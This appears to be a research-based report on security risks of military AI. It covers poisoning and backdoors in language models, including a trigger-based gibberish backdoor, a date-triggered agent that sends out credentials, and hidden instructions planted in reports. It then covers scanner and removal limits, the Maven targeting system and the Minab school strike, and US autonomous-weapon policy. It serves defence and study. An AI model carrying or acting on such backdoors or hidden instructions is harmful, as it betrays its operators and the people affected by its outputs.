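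The same article reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, warned in September 2026 that for three decades the military had not treated its networks as weapons and had put off maintaining them "to our potential peril". Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but he said an attacker with AI can combine several that seem insignificant. He added that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can use before a fix exists, had grown tenfold.

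A long list of minor flaws is much more worrying when an AI agent can search for ways to combine them. An application with 200 vulnerabilities has 200 × 199 = 39,800 ways to use two of them in sequence, and a chain may have more than two steps. Most of these combinations will be useless to an attacker, and people cannot check them all by hand, but an AI agent can try a great many for little money.

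Chaillan thinks the Cloud One hackers probably did not need AI, and so does Taylar Rajic of CSIS, a Washington think tank. If they are right, ordinary methods were probably enough. Chaillan argues that the Air Force should detect such break-ins within minutes. Andrew Lohn of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, wants more attention to fast recovery, but points out that nobody can recover from an attack they haven't noticed.

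One response is to give defenders AI agents too, and the Army is developing some to hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's networks. Stanton agrees that the military must automate more of this work, but he will not allow agents on his network unless their operators understand what the agents are doing. He gives the example of an infantryman in a firefight whose radio depends on the network. An agent that changes a setting to stop a hacker might also cut off the radio.

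An agent can search logs, save evidence and alert people within seconds without that risk. The danger comes when it disconnects parts of the network, but waiting for human approval may give a fast attacker time to spread. Stanton suggested using digital twins, which are software copies of a network, to forecast the effects of an agent's actions before anyone deploys it. This could help commanders decide which disconnections to allow automatically. But the copy has to match the real network, including the radio at the far end, and that will be difficult on networks that the military has neglected for decades.

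## Poisoned training data and altered models

An intruder inside a network can replace an AI model or feed it false data. An enemy can also attack a model without breaking in, by publishing text or pictures and waiting for developers to collect them as training data. Large language models (LLMs), which write and summarize text, are especially exposed because companies train them on enormous amounts of material from public websites.

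### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published the largest test of this kind of poisoning up to that time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

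The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing the trigger followed by gibberish. Anthropic says the researchers chose this harmless effect partly because they could measure it without further training.

With 100 documents the backdoor didn't work. With 250 it worked in models of every size. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. But the 250 documents contained only about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest model trained on 260 billion:

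420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The poison made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text, about 20 times its share in the largest model, but the attack was about equally effective in both, so adding more clean text did not weaken it.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave an existing model extra training. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

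The figure of 250 documents applies only to the gibberish backdoor. The experiment did not test whether that backdoor would survive the further training that companies do before releasing a model. It also did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model complicated behavior, such as taking a malicious action in one particular situation. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than those tested, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect computer code or bypass safeguards.

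The experiment included no military models and none that recognize objects in images. An air force that trains a vehicle detector on its own photographs gives outsiders much less opportunity to poison it. Anthropic considers it harder to get poisoned material into a particular company's training data than to produce enough of it, even when the data comes from the open web. The experiment shows that a huge training set does not by itself protect a model, but it does not show that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a targeting system.

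### Four ways to tamper with a model

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to summarize patrol reports, and an analyst notices that the summaries leave out one road whenever a report mentions a certain village. An enemy could have caused this in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| What the enemy tampered with | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Suspicious examples, or data with no record of its origin | Remove the data and retrain from a model that never learned from it |
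| Model file | A file that differs from the approved copy, or a malware alert | Shut out the intruder and restore the approved copy |
| Supplier | The same fault at other customers, or gaps in the supplier's records | Stop its updates, check its other products and use another model |
| Material the model reads | Hidden instructions in a report, email or web page | Remove the material and limit what the model can do |

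A model file may contain both code and weights, the tables of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Microsoft (2026) points out that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in the file, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they don't help against poisoned weights, because the backdoor is only a pattern in the numbers.

A compromised supplier is harder to detect than an altered file, because the supplier may sign and deliver the poisoned model in the normal way. An army also can't inspect everything it buys. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe years of research for US intelligence agencies on AI backdoors. They judge it impractical for any single organization to fully vet the public data and outside models that modern AI depends on.

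Hostile instructions in a report can mislead a model even when its file and training data are sound. If a model's summary leaves out a road, for example, staff can generate the summary again without the suspect report. If the road then appears, either the report contained an instruction to leave it out, or a village's name in the report may have triggered a backdoor in the model. A hidden instruction is more likely if an unrelated model makes the same mistake with the same report.

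A trigger can also be something nobody would think to remove, such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, with a backdoor that sends out login credentials only when the system's date is in 2026. One defence the paper describes is to inspect the agent's requests to other software, which could stop the theft even if nobody knows the trigger.

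### Withdrawing and restoring a model

The headquarters with the faulty summaries could recover in the following way, which is an illustration and not an official procedure.

1. Withdraw the model. Staff read the patrol reports themselves, and other units with the same model stop relying on it too.
2. Preserve a copy of the model, its settings, its logs and the reports it read, on a computer with no network connection.
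3. Verify the model's digital signature and file hash against records that an intruder could not have changed.
4. Trace the training data to find out who supplied each part, when it arrived and which versions of the model learned from it.
5. Roll back to the latest version that predates the suspected tampering.
6. Retrain if that version is too old to be useful, leaving out the suspect data.
7. Retest the replacement on ordinary reports, on reports that mention the village and on similar names.
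8. Review past summaries, from the day the suspect model entered service, and correct any maps or plans that relied on them.

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file's entire contents. If someone changes even one of a model's weights, the hash of its file will almost certainly change. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. Suppose a supplier trains a model on poisoned data in March and records its hash in April. If the hash still matches when the army checks the file in June, that is good evidence that nobody has altered the file since April, but the model was already poisoned by then. A mismatch would be more informative, because staff would know to look for whoever changed the file.

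Rolling back to an earlier version has a similar weakness. If the supplier released versions in January, March and May, and the poison entered its data in February, going back from the May version to the March one would not remove the backdoor. The January version is free of that poison, but it may perform worse on recent reports. If all three versions were built from the same downloaded model, and it was already poisoned, none of them is safe.

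Developers therefore need to record where their data came from as they collect it. If every document in the largest model's training text had been as long as a poisoned one, about one in 620,000 would have been poisoned. Someone checking documents at random would need to read about 430,000 to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one. But if the poison came from a single website and the records list every document's source, staff can remove everything from that site at once.

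Retraining a poisoned model is quicker than starting again, but less reliable. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, one of their backdoors weakened only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Restarting from a version that was never trained on the suspect data is safer, if one exists.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, the chance of including it at least once in 10,000 random tests is:

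1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

An attacker who chooses a secret phrase can make the chance practically zero. Testers therefore need methods that look for backdoors directly.

### How well can scanners find a backdoor?

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for language models. It doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does, but it does need the model's files. It works in stages:

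1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce parts of their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It searches the outputs for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary requests and measures the model's internal activity and output. A real trigger tends to make the model process the trigger separately from the rest of the request, and makes its answers less varied.
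4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like triggers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, missing about 12 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of them.

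A clean scan is still useful evidence. If 1 per cent of downloaded models have this kind of backdoor and false alarms are rare, a clean scan lowers the chance that a particular model has one to about 0.12 per cent. That figure holds only if the attacker has not designed the backdoor to avoid the scanner. Backdoors with varied outputs are also harder to find. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

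Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which helps the scanner. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But some backdoors require a closer match. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another detection method. When the real trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, this method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Investigators would have had a useful clue but would not have seen the harmful behaviour.

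Another approach is to monitor the model while in use. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether a backdoor is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes scored over 99 per cent on one deliberately poisoned model, even though their training data did not include the trigger. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. As with alarms about manipulated images, most of the probe's alarms could still be false if triggered inputs are rare.

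Poisoned training data can change a model's behavior without a trigger. For example, the model might write slightly unsafe code all the time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that methods which reconstruct triggers cannot work in such cases. Yan, Mo and colleagues also caution in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors with high accuracy on standard tests may not reliably find backdoors in practice.

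TrojAI, the US intelligence programme, began with image classifiers, which are closer to a drone's vehicle detector. Reese and colleagues report that a method for detecting backdoors in one type of AI often failed on another. Even among image classifiers, several methods that worked well on the models they were built for did poorly on models from other rounds of the programme's competition. The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which nobody had planted. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut without touching the training data, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether someone planted it.

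### Removing a backdoor

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors "still unsolved". The TrojAI programme tested ways to protect image classifiers that might have a backdoor. The table gives the results for three of these methods.

| Treatment | Attacks that still worked | Accuracy of poisoned models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
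| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Deleting weights severely damaged models that had nothing wrong with them, so a unit that responded to a false alarm this way could ruin a good model. Correcting the internal signals worked much better, but a 7 per cent success rate for the attack is still high if the enemy can try repeatedly. If the same rate applied to 20 trucks, each carrying the trigger, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one would get past the detector would be 1 − 0.93^20, or about 77 per cent.

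The two better methods also relied on 300 clean reference images. In a separate test of the correction method, 18 per cent of attacks still worked when the reference images resembled the model's normal images, and 29 per cent worked when they didn't. A military unit in a new region might have few suitable images.

Backdoors are also hard to remove from language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which standard safety training failed to remove them, and training against hostile inputs made them harder to detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why finding a backdoor is not enough to remove it. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour it triggered, while switching off other features could stop it.

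*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor. The experiments used an agent with 8 billion parameters and backdoors that could delete files, send emails or transfer money. Some triggers were place names.

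Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original trigger still caused its old action to some extent or began to cause the new one. The second stage of training removed most of the remaining backdoors. The original attack then succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 21 of 22 runs where the agent had learned to carry on with its task, and in 14 of 18 where it had learned to recognize the new trigger and refuse.

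These results are encouraging, but Huang and colleagues could measure them only because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the cleaning worked. An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When the researchers planted several and then trained away one of the originals, 8 of the 60 others they checked in the same models survived.

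For a weapon or a targeting aid, replacing a suspect model is better than trying to clean it. Cleaning makes more sense when no sound replacement exists and an occasional failure is tolerable, as in sorting routine messages that people will read anyway.

### What the Pentagon's 2025 guide asks for

The US Department of Defense's guide to managing AI cybersecurity risk, DoD (2025), covers AI systems from purchase to disposal and applies to the department's components, including the armed services and defence agencies. The guide is advisory, although it cites binding policies.

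The department wants teams to monitor AI systems for departures from their trained behaviour, floods of junk data and hostile queries. Existing policy requires monitoring, but the official who authorizes a system may accept the risk of going without it if they document and justify the decision. Teams must review security controls at least once a year and should scan for vulnerabilities whenever they add a model. Monitoring may catch a backdoor, but only after something has triggered it.

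For recovery, DoD tells organizations to define, before a model enters service, the conditions for retraining it. It notes that containers, which package a model with the software it needs, make it possible to roll back to an earlier version. When administrators fix a flaw in the computers that host a model, engineers need to retest the model. Most of the other measures, including incident handling, backups, records of origin and the retention of earlier configurations, appear only in long lists of security controls.

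The lists have odd gaps. They include file integrity checks during development but not during deployment and use, when an intruder might replace an approved model. They recommend contingency plans for the computers that host a model but not for the model itself. The department describes the lists as a starting point, so components can add the missing measures, and those that rely on AI in combat should do so.

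Each component decides how to implement the guide, which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible, and how much risk to accept. Components must still go through the department's authorization process, but the guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is sufficient. The guide also leaves the department's AI office and system owners to decide how often to check performance and what level is unacceptable.

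There is a good argument for this freedom, since a model that orders spare parts does not need the same protection as one that selects targets. The US Army was already planning for such differences in 2024. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) described a framework with three levels of protection, the strictest for models that the Army cannot allow an enemy to compromise. But the freedom also makes a shared model harder to manage. If two services set different limits for the same model, one may withdraw it while the other still relies on it.

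## Maven in the 2026 Iran war: wrong target data and loss of a supplier

A military can protect its AI models from tampering and still attack the wrong building because its target records are out of date. It can also lose access to a model after a dispute with the company that makes it. In 2026, the year the United States went to war with Iran, the Pentagon had problems with outdated target records and a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside its targeting software.

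### From incoming data to a commander's decision

The Maven Smart System is a US military platform for intelligence and targeting. According to Military Times, Palantir built it under a $1.3 billion contract to help staff who had more information than they could read. It combines satellite pictures, radar data, reports from human sources and other feeds in one program. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that staff can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

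Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher in a field. Image recognition software marks the launcher, and a language model summarizes earlier reports about the area. Maven can suggest the launcher as a target, rank it against others and compare ways of attacking it, including the fuel and weapons each would need. Staff check the suggestion and a commander decides, so Maven is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon system.

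Accounts differ on how much Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which directed the war, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once staff approve it.

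The pace of the strikes is less disputed. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kane and Chaudhry give a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

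The rate of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long people spent thinking about each, because many people worked at once and could have studied fixed targets, such as bases, years before the war. According to Albergotti, the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while Central Command has built up its list of fixed targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinize it.

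### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School, a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while some Iranian officials say it is above 175. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

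Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons had hit the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the compound. A stray missile is therefore unlikely, and it is more likely that somebody had listed the school as part of the base.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Reuters reported in March that an initial US military investigation had found US forces likely responsible. In September a UN fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said the United States had failed to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. It called these failures reckless, not merely negligent, and a war crime. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than that of a criminal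 trial.

President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." He later accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school itself for military purposes.

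The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. More than two dozen senators had asked in July for an unclassified version and a list of corrective actions, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing.

Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials. Reuters' sources said that the people who prepared the target files appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. In Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources said that the databases contained warnings about severely outdated intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

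The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not pass information to one another. These accounts are reasonably consistent, since a note that never reached the target list would have left the list out of date.

### Was AI to blame?

No published finding attributes the strike to an AI error. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault, but the Pentagon has not published what they found. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials blamed "an over-reliance on AI" as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. He doesn't say what the staff relied on AI to do, so this claim is much less well supported than the claim about old intelligence.

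Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Both companies have an obvious interest in avoiding blame. Amodei's statement leaves open whether Claude had a role, and Anthropic cannot check if it cannot see how the military uses Claude.

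Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame human analysts. They say the analysts failed to recognize changes in satellite pictures, such as new walls and a separate entrance, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. A simple internet search might have revealed the error, since the school had its own website.

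This is plausible, but some of the evidence concerns how the military usually selects targets rather than what happened in this case. Albergotti also wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN later reported that the databases contained warnings, which makes that harder to accept unless the warnings reached commanders but not the reviewers.

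AI could also have contributed without choosing the school. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the material behind each target, so "mistakes will be made". If Maven allowed a much longer list of targets for the first day, staff may have had less time to recheck each one. But a commander can rush without AI, and CNN's sources did not blame Maven for the rush. To settle the question, investigators would have to find out how the school got onto that day's list and whether anyone would have rechecked it if the list had been shorter.

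### Why old data cause no alarm

The methods for catching an intruder or a poisoned model don't help with outdated records, because nobody has broken in, the model's file matches its hash, and the software works as designed. A ten-year-old record of a base looks just like one from last week unless the screen shows its date.

If a map, a target list and a language model's summary all draw on the same old record, they will agree, as the US command posts did in the false alarm of 1979. This agreement can make staff even less likely to question the target because of automation bias, which contributed to the Patriot shootdowns.

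A strike based on an old record may look like a success. In its early damage assessment, the military checks, among other things, whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. A weapon that hits the coordinates in the record passes this check, so someone also has to find out what was actually there.

The risk grows with the age of the records. Suppose that each year 0.5 per cent of the sites on a target list change in a way that would make an attack unlawful, for example because a school opens in a former barracks. The share that has changed since the last check is:

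Checked ten years ago: 1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%

Checked one month ago: 1 − 0.995^(1/12) ≈ 0.04%

In a list of 1,000 targets, about 49 records would be wrong if the list were old and less than one if it were fresh. The example shows why a date is informative, though the real rate of change is unknown and would differ between a remote radar station and a compound in a town.

Rechecking targets need not take long. At 30 minutes each, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. Albergotti writes that thousands of people work on the military's target lists, so there seem to be enough people to do this before a planned attack. Recent satellite pictures may be harder to get, and 30 minutes may be too little for a crowded site. Analysts could start with the targets that have the oldest records and those closest to homes.

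### Which safeguards were in use?

The table compares possible safeguards with the public evidence about them.

| Safeguard | What it does | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and warnings on records | Tells staff which records are old | CNN's sources say the databases had warnings and commanders bypassed them |
| Fresh check before a strike | Catches changes since the last review | Albergotti describes a usual human review in the last 24 to 48 hours |
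| Block on expired records | Stops a strike until someone rechecks the site or a named officer accepts the risk | None |
| Search of public information | Finds schools and clinics in websites and business listings | None as a routine step |
| Recall by source | Halts every target that depends on a bad source | None |

The warnings apparently worked as designed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also says they repeatedly called for the intelligence to be verified again. A warning is a weak safeguard if a commander in a hurry can dismiss it. Blocking expired records would be stronger, although commanders would need a way to override it if, say, a missile launcher were about to fire. Requiring a named officer to record the reason would make overrides rarer and easier to investigate.

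The last-minute review has a different weakness, because it relies on reviewers becoming suspicious and an old record gives them little reason to be. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice something odd normally ask for image recognition software to compare new and old satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove the need for suspicion, and would be a good use of AI because people could then look at the few sites that have changed.

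Larry Lewis, who also studied the Patriot shootdowns, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody checks, and that AI can speed up these errors if it just copies what the military already does. He said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". A search for nearby schools is fairly ordinary software, so it is hard to excuse leaving it out because nobody asked for it, if that is what happened.

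Suspending every target that relies on a faulty source is the nearest equivalent to withdrawing a faulty model. Suppose 60 of 1,000 targets depend on the same ten-year-old survey, and one of them turns out to be a school. A commander could suspend the other 59 within minutes and continue with the remaining 940, but only if each target's record lists its sources. Otherwise, the commander would have to either suspend all the targets or continue with 59 doubtful ones among them.

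This mattered after Minab because the war continued. Evidence began to emerge within a week that old intelligence had contributed to the strike, and more than half of the campaign's 13,000 strikes came after 11 March. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could use it. Central Command may have rechecked its other old records anyway, but it has not said so publicly.

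### Losing a supplier

Maven's users could also lose the language model while it is still working properly. A supplier can refuse certain uses, go bankrupt or stop supporting an old version, and a government can order a supplier to withdraw a product.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's attempts to enforce limits on how the military used Claude. The company has a reasonable case for limits, since it may know better than its customers where its model is unreliable. The military's worry is also reasonable, because a commander cannot count on a tool that a company might restrict during an operation.

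On 1 May 2026, after the dispute, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Until then, it had no approved replacement for its only supplier on those networks. Before the Pentagon can use another model in Maven, somebody still has to connect it, test it and train staff to use it. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match the increase in suppliers.

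On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No public evidence shows whether this affected military users, who may have had separate copies or been using older models. Still, the case shows that another part of the US government could cut off a model the Pentagon uses, and having eight American suppliers would not help if one order covered them all.

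People can take over some of the work. If each target has 40 pages of reports and an analyst needs two minutes a page, reading everything about 1,000 targets takes:

1,000 × 40 × 2 minutes = 80,000 minutes ≈ 1,333 hours

That would occupy 167 analysts for an eight-hour shift. A headquarters with fewer analysts would have to attack fewer targets or read less about each, and it should decide in advance to attack fewer. A second model that staff have already tested would preserve more of the speed. Keeping the last approved version on the military's own computers would also help, if the contract allowed it, though that version would eventually become outdated.

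### Why a replacement needs new tests

A new model can score as well as the old one on a general test, yet staff may miss more of its errors because it makes different mistakes. Suppose the old model makes 40 errors in 1,000 summaries, mostly in place names. Staff have learned to check place names and catch 30 of the errors, so they miss 10. The new model also makes 40 errors, but mostly in dates. If staff keep checking place names and catch only 8, they miss 32.

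A small change in format can be just as dangerous. A latitude of 30 degrees 30 minutes equals 30.5 degrees. If the new model writes it as "30.30" and the next program reads that as a decimal, the position moves by 0.2 degrees, or about 22 kilometres. Engineers would probably catch this error quickly, but only if they test the model together with the software around it.

Performance also varies greatly by task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Current models may do much better, but with a range that wide, a good result on one task is weak evidence of performance on another, so a model that summarizes maintenance reports well still needs testing on target files.

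### Is 30 days enough?

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, published in January 2026, requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law requires them. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, again called for adopting new models within a month and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

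The memorandum also makes assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, it does not assign this work to an office or direct any money to it.

Slow approval can leave soldiers with a model several versions behind and let an enemy adopt a better one first. A department that can install and test a new model within a month will also recover much faster when it loses a supplier. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers to adoption were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon removed them without building enough capacity to test what it adopts. They also warn that failing to work out how a model fails defeats the purpose of adopting it quickly, because operators learn to distrust the model and stop using it.

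Whether 30 days is enough depends on how many people do the testing. Suppose the Pentagon wants 95 per cent confidence that a model makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 target summaries. The number of independent tests it must pass without a single serious error is:

ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

If an analyst needs 30 minutes to check each result, the checking takes about 1,500 hours, or 50 hours a day for 30 days. Six or seven analysts could do it. But testing models from eight suppliers on ten tasks each would need about 500 analysts, and a single serious error would require more tests. Installing the model on secure networks would also leave the analysts less of the month for checking.

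The deadline is therefore feasible for a few important tasks if the test cases and analysts are ready before the model arrives. It would be sensible to let new models sort supply reports within a month but keep them out of targeting until they pass their tests, however long that takes. Meanwhile, the new model could summarize the same target files as the old one, and staff could compare the two summaries but use only the old model's. This takes little extra effort while the old model still works. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, commanders have to choose between an untested model and slower work by hand.

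Extra speed also became less useful as the Iran war went on. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. With few targets left, the Pentagon could have taken longer to check both the targets and the models that helped to find them.

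## US Directive 3000.09: rules for stopping an autonomous weapon

Maven suggests targets but doesn't fire weapons, so Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply to it. The Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It binds the whole department, but it is internal policy, not law, so the department can change it without Congress's approval. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which also uses armed drones.

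The directive determines which autonomous weapons need an extra review but bans no particular type, Lawfare explains, although many people believe it bans them all. It also sets requirements for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from the review, and some of these requirements concern what happens when a weapon goes wrong.

### What the 2023 text requires

The table sorts the Department of Defense's main requirements into two kinds. Some prescribe a response, meaning what a person or system must do after a failure. Others prescribe a design property, such as an off switch, and leave its use to the people in charge.

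| Subject | Requirement | Response or design property |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | A weapon that cannot stay within its limits ends the engagement or asks the operator | Response by the weapon |
| Deactivation | Operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off | Design property |
| System status | The controls give operators transparent feedback | Design property |
| Tampering and spoofing | The weapon has anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and AI that resists attacks | Design property |
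| Monitoring in service | The armed service watches for changes that call for more testing | Response by the organization |
| Reprogramming | Tests show that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough | Design property |
| Changes to the system | Engineers retest it to check that its safety features still work | Response by the organization |
| Senior review | Three senior officials approve the weapon before development and before fielding | Neither, because it comes before any failure in service |

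Only the first requirement covers what a weapon must do during an attack. Suppose a commander lets a drone attack tanks inside a marked area for 20 minutes. After 18 minutes, it detects a tank four minutes' flight away. The drone can't finish in time, so it must break off or get further input from its operator. If an enemy is jamming the link to the operator, it must break off.

But if the tank is only one minute away, the drone is still within its limits, and the directive doesn't require it to stop just because the link has failed. A commander who wants it to stop would have to make a working link one of the limits. The directive leaves room for this by mentioning "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" besides time and area.

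The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. His reading is right, but the directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander could allow a weapon to search a whole province for a week.

The rule on deactivation is less specific. It requires a clear procedure for operators to switch a function off, but doesn't state when they should use it or who can order it. An off switch would not have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado a reason to doubt what their screen showed.

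The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter, requiring that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. This allows some damage. If a gun engages a new target every four seconds and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice an error and press the stop button, the gun will engage two more targets before it stops. That might be acceptable if the targets are incoming shells, but not if they are airliners.

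Both organizational responses lead to more testing. If monitoring shows that a weapon's surroundings have changed, for example because the enemy has started putting tyres on its bombers, the armed service must consider whether the weapon needs new tests. The directive doesn't require anyone to withdraw the weapon during those tests.

The directive's demand for fast reprogramming can also conflict with its demand for retesting. Engineers might retrain a model in two days and then need two months to show that its safety features still work. The directive leaves the department to decide how much testing is "appropriate". A correction can also reach troops too late, as the Patriot's did in 1991.

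### Senior review, exceptions and the waiver

Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the three officials conducting the senior review must verify that operators can deactivate it, that someone is monitoring it and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. They must review it again if a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which is a problem for learned models because a small change in training can have large effects.

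Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, if they have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

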